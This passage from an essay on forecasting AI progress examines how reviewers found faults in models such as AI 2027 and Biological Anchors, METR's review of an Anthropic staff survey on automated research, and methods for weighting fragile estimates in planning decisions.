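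A backcast requires historical data and a model that can run from an earlier date. When titotal ran the *AI 2027* speed-up term backwards, it gave far too low a value for 2022. To fit both 2022 and 2025, the equation would have needed a final speed-up of only 1.17, but the forecasters had chosen 5.5 and 8.5. A backcast is much less informative about effects that have not started yet. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said his belief in eventual superexponential growth depends little on past data, so he gives fitting the past some weight, but not much. That position is defensible, but it leaves the assumption that most affects the date largely untested.

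In an independent rebuild, someone rewrites the model from its description, without looking at the original code, and compares the results. If they differ, either the code or the description is wrong. A rebuild can catch bugs like the one that moved the *AI 2027* median by nine months, because someone who programmed the intended rule would have got different multipliers. Reproducing a single published graph is a similar check that takes less work. Lifland did this after titotal's criticism, by plotting real simulation runs against the team's graph. A rebuild does not test the assumptions in the description.

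Research time should go to the inputs that matter most, and a rough sensitivity analysis can rank the inputs before the research starts. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, using the older studies of algorithmic progress that she mentions moves the date by about 5 years. Switching between her short-horizon and long-horizon training requirements moves it by 12.6 years. Dividing ten days of research in proportion would give seven to the training requirement and three to algorithmic progress. Cotra was therefore right to spend most of her time on the requirement, but she spent too little on algorithmic progress. The division should also depend on how much research could improve each estimate. Another month of research on the brain might have settled nothing, while measurements of language models could have replaced a study of six image classifiers.

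The *AI 2027* forecasters made a similar mistake with the 10 per cent figure, which Lifland told AXRP they had set because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the later model, he first judged how much harder some increases in task length were than others, without knowing what those judgements implied for the curve's shape. He then chose the curve that fitted them best, giving some weight to past data. This method still relies on intuition, but it makes it harder to choose a number because of the date it produces.

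The last check is for the forecaster to write down, before new data arrive, which results would move the forecast and by how much. This makes an unexpected result harder to explain away. The AI Futures team's three-parameter uplift model is a simplified example. With Kokotajlo's medians, coding uplift rises from 2x in August 2026 to 5x in June 2027, and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If uplift is only 3x in June 2027, the speedup beyond 1x has doubled once in ten months instead of twice, and the same formula moves the Automated Coder to early 2030.

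In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues announced a tentative plan to update their forecasts every quarter. A schedule makes it harder to publish only when the results are favorable, but it does not commit the team to a particular response. The probabilities they published in August for the speed-up to AI research were more useful, because readers could see that METR's November assessment counted against those probabilities.

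### Who found which fault

The next table lists faults that reviewers or the modellers themselves have reported. Times run from the model's publication.

| Fault | Model | Who found it | Practice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress set far too low | Biological Anchors | Hobbhahn suspected it, Crox compared it with measurements | Checking inputs against newer data | About 2 years, then 5 |
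| Starting horizon hardly affects the superexponential curve | *AI 2027* timelines | mambo-12345 | Absurd input | Within 11 weeks |
| Fixed 10% with no range or explanation | *AI 2027* timelines | titotal | Restating in equations | 11 weeks |
| RE-Bench curve missing from the simulation | *AI 2027* timelines | titotal | Comparing text with code | 11 weeks |
| Speed-up from AI contradicts the past | *AI 2027* timelines | titotal, and the forecasters later disclosed the bug | Backcast | 11 weeks, then 8 months |
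| Diminishing returns to research ignored | *AI 2027* timelines | Lifland, after criticism from Peter Johnson | Outside comments | Under 2 months |
| AI beyond human level effectively ignored, in Greenblatt's view | GATE | Ryan Greenblatt | Invited review | Published with the model |
| No time allowed for retraining | AI Futures Model | Disclosed by its authors, who name no finder | Revising the model's structure | 8 months |
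| Present progress treated as if AI gave no help | AI Futures Model | Disclosed by its authors, who name no finder | Revising the code | 8 months |
| Missing answer counted as a "no" | Anthropic's staff survey | METR | Comparing a summary with the records | Under 3 months |

The growth rate in Biological Anchors took longest to correct because the decisive evidence did not exist in 2020. Also, the model in Crox's comparison was Davidson's later one, which had reused the low figure. But anyone could find out how much the growth rate mattered before that evidence existed. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra discussed which parameters were most important and gave readers an interactive version where they could change them.

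Outsiders found the main faults in the *AI 2027* model within weeks because the code was short and public. Lifland told AXRP that Johnson had raised problems before titotal did, but had not written a long post about them. Lifland's May revision already included the range for the 10 per cent figure when titotal's critique came out.

The missing retraining time is harder to catch because the code can be correct even when the model leaves out a real-world step. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) omitted this delay until Lifland and colleagues corrected it the following August. Davidson's 2023 model had left out the same delay. A reviewer can find such gaps by listing the steps a company takes to turn a new idea into a better AI and checking the model for each one. The team expects to find more gaps. Halstead, one of the August update's three authors, gave a 25 per cent chance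 to unmodelled delays that would make the takeoff he forecast last at least six months.

The August update also corrected a simplifying assumption. The earlier code treated the current rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. As AI began to speed up research, this made the model underestimate how much effective compute each recent gain in ability had required, and therefore how long the remaining gains would take. The assumption was a harmless approximation at first, which is a reason to review a model again even if nobody has changed it.

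The table is a biased sample of faults because it contains only those that somebody found and reported, and well-known models attract more critics. titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to critique it when the scenario kept spreading. A model that influences a few officials in private may never attract such a critic.

### How modellers organised their reviews

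The *AI 2027* team sent private drafts to many readers. According to titotal, the team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some saw only parts of it. Private comments can improve the work, but outsiders cannot see what each reader checked, and a large number of readers may make the model look better tested than it is.

Open Philanthropy published the reviews of Carlsmith's report, and had invited some of the reviewers because it expected them to disagree. Later readers can see where the reviewers differ at each step, and which objections the author had already heard.

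Epoch AI also published reviews of its economic model, GATE. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt says he spent around three hours on the model and skipped or skimmed some sections. He credits GATE with a better account of how profits from automation pay for more chip factories. He mainly objects to how GATE treats the limits of software progress, AI's growing research ability, and how fast AI could expand chip production. He calls its assumptions on these points "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people.

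Greenblatt also ran GATE and compared its output with his own forecast. In three hours, he found that the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median takeoff, but he could not tell which inputs caused the difference. He thought that no available setting would reproduce his view, but was unsure, partly because he had trouble with the website and one simulation never finished. Epoch AI's documentation explains the default settings, so a reviewer with more time could trace each one back to its evidence. That kind of work reveals problems such as GATE's apparent mixing of 2020 and 2025 baselines for the training requirement. Because Greenblatt stated how long he spent, readers can better judge how much to infer from his silence about other parts of the model.

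Prizes attract people the modeller would not have thought to invite. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest, with top prizes of $50,000, for new arguments about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The AI Futures Project invited alternatives to its scenario, but Lifland told AXRP that the submissions were less exciting than the team had hoped. Essay prizes favour new arguments and alternative stories, and few people would enter one to report that a formula multiplies the wrong term. A bounty for errors rewards such reports. The project's bounty programme paid titotal $500, but titotal had done the work unpaid in spare time. Lifland would like more readers to pick the parameter they think his team estimated worst and explain why, which is a much smaller job than reviewing the whole model.

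A standing service could pay reviewers in advance. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research publicly and give structured ratings. The paper also tests whether OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro can review papers by the same criteria. AI agents are well suited to comparing text with code, rebuilding a model and trying extreme inputs, because a person can check what they find. Judging whether the model has the right form is harder to delegate to them, since METR found in November 2026 that AI still did poorly on work without a clear test of success.

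### METR's review of a staff survey

Reviewers can see some evidence only if they have access to private records. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed it could.

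The records show a less clear-cut result, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Eleven people chose the lowest answer at first and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five, and four then agreed that the model fell short. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

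The design of the question was a more serious problem than the miscount. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have produced a perfect result. METR recommended adding an option below 1 per cent. The survey also told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the label on the key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but had seen only summaries of those conversations.

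METR objected to the argument as well as the data. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without full automation, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. METR still agreed that the risk from this model was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer therefore has to judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it.

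The review took about seven weeks from the day Anthropic shared its private material. Anthropic could veto publication. METR published the review without redactions, and it wants to remove the general veto from future reviews. As long as a developer can veto publication, readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have been published.

### Why readers missed the faults that mattered

Early readers of *AI 2027* missed the problems in its timelines model, even though at least one of them, the AI critic Gary Marcus, had received the full draft with all the background research, according to a commenter on titotal's post. The scenario was the main piece, and people who received the background research did not necessarily check it. A long list of readers can therefore provide little checking, as a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows. If each reader who opens the write-up has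 a 5 per cent chance of testing the equations, it is almost certain that someone will test them if 200 readers open it, but the chance is only 23 per cent if five do. Asking one competent person to test the equations takes less work and is more reliable.

Timing made the problem worse. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished its timelines and takeoff forecasts after its forecast of computing power. A serious error found at that stage would have required a major rewrite of the story. Reviewing a model is easiest before anyone has based a story, budget or policy on its output.

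Critics of Biological Anchors had other reasons to examine the wrong inputs. The anchors were the unfamiliar part of the report, and readers needed no data to object to counting the computations of nematodes. The figure for algorithmic progress looked ordinary and came from a published measurement, and nobody had a much better one. Many critics also suspected that the forecast was too bold, which would have led them to look for inputs that overstated the pace of progress rather than understated it.

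*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the attention to the anchors was justified. It gives the example of an economist who predicts reasonable growth but includes a 10 per cent chance of the Second Coming and a 10 per cent chance that aliens arrive with advanced technology. The two extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister would still distrust the rest of the forecast. Strange inputs are a fair reason to examine the whole method, but they don't show a reviewer which number to correct. Dropping the extreme anchors would have changed Cotra's date far less than correcting algorithmic progress. A reviewer who first ranks the inputs by how much they affect the result is less likely to spend all their time on whichever one looks oddest.

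### Checks from other fields

Sensitivity auditing, a review procedure from outside AI risk, covers a model's purpose and presentation as well as its numbers. Saltelli and several co-authors proposed it in 2013 as a wider check than sensitivity analysis. Its seven rules include looking for hidden assumptions, checking whether the modelers have understated uncertainty in the inputs, finding the sensitive assumptions before critics do, and asking whether the calculation answers the question that matters ("do the right sums").

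Most of these auditing rules apply directly to AI risk models. METR's point about partial automation is that Anthropic calculated the wrong thing, since it addressed full automation when a lesser degree could also be dangerous. The rule against using mathematics for show covers titotal's complaint that the *AI 2027* graph looked like the output of a model but was not. The rules do not say what to do when every available model rests on guesses, so an audit can show that a forecast is fragile without providing a better one.

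In 2012 the UK's Department for Transport cancelled a competition to run the West Coast rail franchise after finding mistakes in its own calculations. This costly failure led to the Aqua Book, the government's guide to quality in analysis, which the Treasury published in 2015. The guide gives separate roles to the people who commission an analysis, do it and assure its quality. It also distinguishes verification, which tests whether the analysts built the model correctly, from validation, which tests whether the model suits its purpose. A reviewer can verify a takeoff model by rebuilding it independently. Fully validating the model would require a takeoff to compare it with, so for now reviewers can only test parts of it against the past and ask experts about the rest.

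The separation of roles is harder to copy. A government department can refuse to use a model until someone has signed it off, but many AI forecasts come from small groups that publish on their own websites, and nobody commissioned them. Whoever plans to use the forecast is then responsible for having it reviewed. A foundation or ministry can give the code to a named person who did not build the model, then publish what that person checked and how long they spent.

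The Aqua Book also asks for checking in proportion to what is at stake. In a simplified example with invented costs, a foundation is about to use a forecast to allocate $100 million, and an independent rebuild of the forecast would cost $50,000. If a serious error would waste half the money, the rebuild pays for itself if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of preventing that loss. For someone who uses the same forecast only to choose next month's reading, an hour of testing it with absurd inputs is enough.

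## Deciding how much weight a fragile estimate deserves

A review can show that a forecast is fragile, but the planner still has to decide what to do. People who agree about a model's faults can still disagree about how much weight to give it.

### The dispute over weak models

titotal does not object to rough models and thinks they can be a useful exercise. The objection is to people taking "shoddy toy models" seriously enough to base life decisions on them, which titotal had seen happen with *AI 2027*. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and thought the timelines model had neither. To show how little the data settle, titotal drew six curves that all fit METR's time horizons, provided one accepts a plausible-sounding reason for ignoring some of the points. They put the arrival of a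 superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal's advice was to look for plans that survive extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could "blow up in your face".

Lifland considered the model the least bad one available. He said that publishing it let readers see where the scenario's dates came from and let other people criticise the model or build a better one. He conceded that the write-up should perhaps have warned more prominently that many inputs were judgements. He was reluctant to add the warning because people outside the field might then dismiss the forecast entirely, though he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning.

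Being the least bad model is a weak recommendation if all the models are poor. One reader gave two examples of formal work that they thought people would have been better off without. One was the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output. The other was a paper on government debt that European politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it.

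Defenders of *AI 2027* replied that nobody acts without a model. Someone who ignores the forecast and stays in the same job is relying on an unstated assumption, perhaps that staying put is usually right. They are right, and ignoring a forecast is therefore not a neutral choice, but this doesn't show that the explicit model is better than the unstated one. titotal declined to offer an alternative model, yet was confident that software alone would not cause an intelligence explosion. That is also a structural assumption, and the available data on research and computing power do not settle it.

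People also disagree about how closely a model should match the past. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. Time horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend, which gives him some support.

Outsiders can correct a fragile estimate only if it is published. Critics of Cotra's estimate could see which input to examine because she had published an admission that she had barely studied algorithmic progress. One market analyst thought she should have kept the estimate private, on the view that a number with enough caveats should not be published. The analyst recalled having to estimate in 2015 how much carbon fibre the car industry would buy in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart, so the analyst published a report without a figure. It explained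 the omission and set out the possible paths in a flowchart, with a suggested response to each.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander warns against a different mistake, which he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. People notice that a forecast could be wrong, conclude that the future is uncertain, and go on believing that nothing unusual will happen. But a forecast can be wrong in either direction. Cotra's date now looks too late, so anyone who dismissed it as speculative and assumed an even later date was further off. Alexander recommends treating such forecasts as small updates from near-total to partial uncertainty.

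### Allowing for a wrong model

The formula for flawed arguments from Ord and colleagues, which averages the estimates with and without the model according to the planner's confidence in it, makes Alexander's point exact. Suppose a model puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. A planner is 70 per cent confident in the model and would put the risk at 20 per cent if it were unsound. The planner's estimate is then

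0.05 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.035 + 0.06 = 9.5%

Nearly two thirds of this estimate comes from the case in which the model is wrong. A planner who doubts the model therefore moves towards the fallback estimate, the one they would use without the model, which may be higher or lower than the model's. The next table keeps the model's output at 5 per cent and varies the other two numbers.

| Confidence in the model | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 20% | Fallback of 50% |
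|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 70% | 3.8% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

The correction also lowers very high estimates. With 70 per cent confidence and a fallback of 20 per cent, Soares's estimate of 77 per cent falls to 60 per cent.

Ord and colleagues estimate confidence in an argument by dividing it into its background theory, specific model and calculations. For a forecast of AI progress, the theory might be that more effective compute keeps producing more capable AI, the model is the shape of the curve, and the calculations are the code. If a planner gives the theory a 90 per cent chance of being adequate, the model an 80 per cent chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 97 per cent chance of being correct, multiplying these gives about 70 per cent confidence in the argument.

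Even a 97 per cent chance that the calculations are correct may be too high. Ord and colleagues use studies of hospital dosing errors to suggest that a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. At that rate, a model with 300 such calculations has a 26 per cent chance of at least one mistake, although many mistakes would barely change the answer.

"Probing the Improbable" treats theories and models as "adequate" or inadequate rather than correct or incorrect, since Newton's mechanics is good enough for many purposes despite being wrong in detail. How much confidence a model deserves therefore depends on what it is used for. A forecast that could be off by three years may be good enough for choosing a research career but useless for deciding whether to cancel next year's grants.

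A second, independent argument makes it less likely that the planner is relying entirely on flawed reasoning. If two such arguments each have a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, there is a 9 per cent chance that both are. The three methods that agreed in the AI Futures team's August forecast give less protection than this, because they share a simulation and one person chose all the thresholds.

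The fallback is the hardest number to justify, since it has to come from judgement or from a different model. Planners who already know the forecast may let it influence their fallback without noticing. Writing down the fallback before reading the forecast reduces this problem.

### One chain of reasoning or many rough arguments

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, describes another way to limit the influence of a shaky calculation. Sequence thinking puts every consideration into one model, takes a best guess for each input and accepts the result. Cluster thinking weighs the conclusions of several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of the less robust ones. Karnofsky uses "robustness" to mean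 roughly the chance that a conclusion would survive more information and thought.

His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then marks the estimates down for uncertainty. The thinker halves the vaccination estimate twice, leaving a quarter of it, and cuts the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn, leaving one part in 8,000. Even after these cuts, the space charity comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, as it easily could be when the calculation counts all the people who might live on other planets.

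A cluster thinker can accept the same numbers and still choose the vaccination charity. The calculation for the space charity is so uncertain that it counts only a little in that charity's favour. The vaccination charity has a more reliable calculation, a better organisation and expert support. Under this approach, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times better.

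Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, mainly because one missing or badly estimated input can ruin a long chain of reasoning. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a subject, since it exposes assumptions to criticism and can lead to conclusions that conventional opinion would rule out. When a calculation is robust enough, as in much of engineering, the two methods agree.

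On this view, a planner should build or study models like Cotra's to learn which inputs matter, but should not base a budget on one model alone. Karnofsky later defended Cotra's report as a way to limit the range of plausible dates, which fits this approach.

Cluster thinking often favours what Karnofsky calls "regression to normality", which means demanding stronger evidence for stranger conclusions. That would have worked badly for forecasting AI in recent years, when superforecasters and the public underestimated progress more than specialists did. Karnofsky reports that he at first resisted some arguments about global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, but later concluded that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought. A cluster thinker's weights are also hard to inspect, so other people may be unable to find the mistake in a bad decision.

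### How modellers adjusted their own results

Forecasters rarely adopt their models' outputs unchanged. Lifland moved the *AI 2027* timelines model's date from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown errors in the model. This adjustment looked right to him in August 2026 but looked like a mistake by November. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that he had again adjusted the new model's dates later, but by less, because the team had tested it more thoroughly. He also thought shortages of training data could cause delays the model left out.

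Halstead adjusted his probabilities directly. In August his version of the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. That is equivalent to 80 per cent confidence in the model, with fallbacks of 20 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

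0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

He also adjusted the model's takeoff length in both directions. He allowed for unknown delays, and he capped most of his simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years because the model ignores AI's help in designing and making hardware.

Kokotajlo barely changed his result, moving his date only one month earlier.

Lifland and Halstead both allowed for unknown errors by making the Automated Coder's arrival later or less likely by a given date. Unforeseen obstacles are a good reason for this, but unforeseen accelerations are possible too. Cotra had also adjusted her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress downward, and measured progress turned out to be much faster. These cases show that a cautious-looking adjustment can increase the error, but they are too few to prove a general bias, particularly as the Automated Coder has not arrived.

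A better allowance for unknown errors would also have led readers to assign a higher probability to surprisingly fast progress. Suppose a reader in August was 80 per cent confident in Kokotajlo's version of the model, and thought that if it was wrong, there was a 20 per cent chance of the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's assessment. If we take the model's own figure for that speed-up as 4 per cent, the combined probability is 7.2 per cent, almost twice as high. The result would still have been a surprise, but a smaller one.

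### Testing whether the estimate changes the decision

A planner can often choose an action without settling which forecast is right. To check, they can list the available actions, find the value of the uncertain input at which the best action changes, and ask whether the true value could plausibly be on either side of it.

In a simplified example with invented values, a foundation thinks advanced AI will arrive in either 2 years or 15. It can spend its whole budget on a fast plan, such as testing current models and preparing for emergencies, spend it all on a slow plan, such as training researchers and building institutions, or split the money between them.

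| Plan | Value if AI arrives in 2 years | Value if AI arrives in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 |
| Slow | 1 | 8 |
| Split | 7 | 6 |

If p is the probability of arrival in 2 years, the average values are

Fast: 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p

Slow: 1p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 7p

Split: 7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p

With only the fast and slow plans available, the better choice changes when p is 36 per cent, where both are worth 5.5. If the split plan is also available, it is the best whenever p is between 25 and 50 per cent, so two advisers who estimate 30 and 45 per cent would both choose it and don't need to agree on the date.

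The AI Futures team's November forecast gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which sets a minimum for the chance of arrival within two years. The slow plan is not the best choice anywhere in that range. A more sceptical planner might take the forecast's midpoint of 50 per cent, give the forecast even odds of being sound, and assume a 5 per cent chance if it is not. The combined probability is 27.5 per cent, which only just favours the split. The slow plan becomes best if the planner's confidence in the forecast falls below 44 per cent. Such a small drop would change the decision, so checking the forecast is worth this planner's effort.

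Planners may spend months debating the arrival date and hardly any time on what their programmes could achieve by then, but the values in the table need the same test as the date. If the fast plan can achieve only half of what the foundation hopes in two years, its value in the two-year case falls from 10 to 5, and the flip point between the fast and slow plans rises from 36 to 56 per cent.

The example also illustrates titotal's advice to look for robust plans. The worst result is 6 for the split, 3 for the fast plan and 1 for the slow one, so a planner who won't assign any probability to the date can still choose the split. One of *AI 2027*'s defenders agreed that people should mostly avoid actions that would backfire if AI took a long time to arrive, but added that planning for uncertainty still requires a rough idea of how likely each case is.

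Critics of this advice say there may be no good middle course. In AI policy, someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might seek influence with the current government, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade acquiring expertise. Doing half of each could fail in both cases. If the split in the example were worth only 5 whenever AI arrived, it would still have the best worst case, but it would never have the highest average value. The planner would then need a probability to choose between the fast and slow plans.

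### How models have influenced decisions

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a high priority in 2016 because it considered the problem important, neglected and possible to make progress on. Cotra's Biological Anchors report came four years later, so it did not prompt that decision. It is less clear how much her forecast affected later grants. One critic judged that the report had probably worsened the policies of effective altruists, the philanthropic movement around the foundation, but named no decision it had changed. Its influence on other models is clearer, since Davidson's takeoff model and GATE both drew on it. A planner who consulted all three was therefore relying partly on the same guesses.

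*AI 2027* reached many more people. According to figures titotal quotes from the team, almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. A writer who looked for people changing their lives in response concluded that they were mostly taking reasonable precautions, such as saving less for a few years or delaying having children. These choices are easier to defend as a hedge against advanced AI arriving early than as a response to a firm date. Alexander had suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Anyone who planned for 2027 as the expected date therefore gave the scenario more weight than its writers did.

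The financial stakes can also be large, as Aschenbrenner's multibillion-dollar hedge fund shows. An investor in such a fund needs the forecast to be right about timing, since a prediction that comes true several years late can still lose money.

The AI Futures team used its November forecast to argue for urgent political action. It called for AI companies to pause or substantially slow development of their most advanced models, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But the team had already published a plan for such an agreement and proposals for American regulation before its August update, when it was still forecasting later dates. The new dates made the case more urgent without changing the team's basic recommendation. A government that doubts the 2027 date therefore still has to consider whether the proposals would be worthwhile if AI arrived in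 2030.
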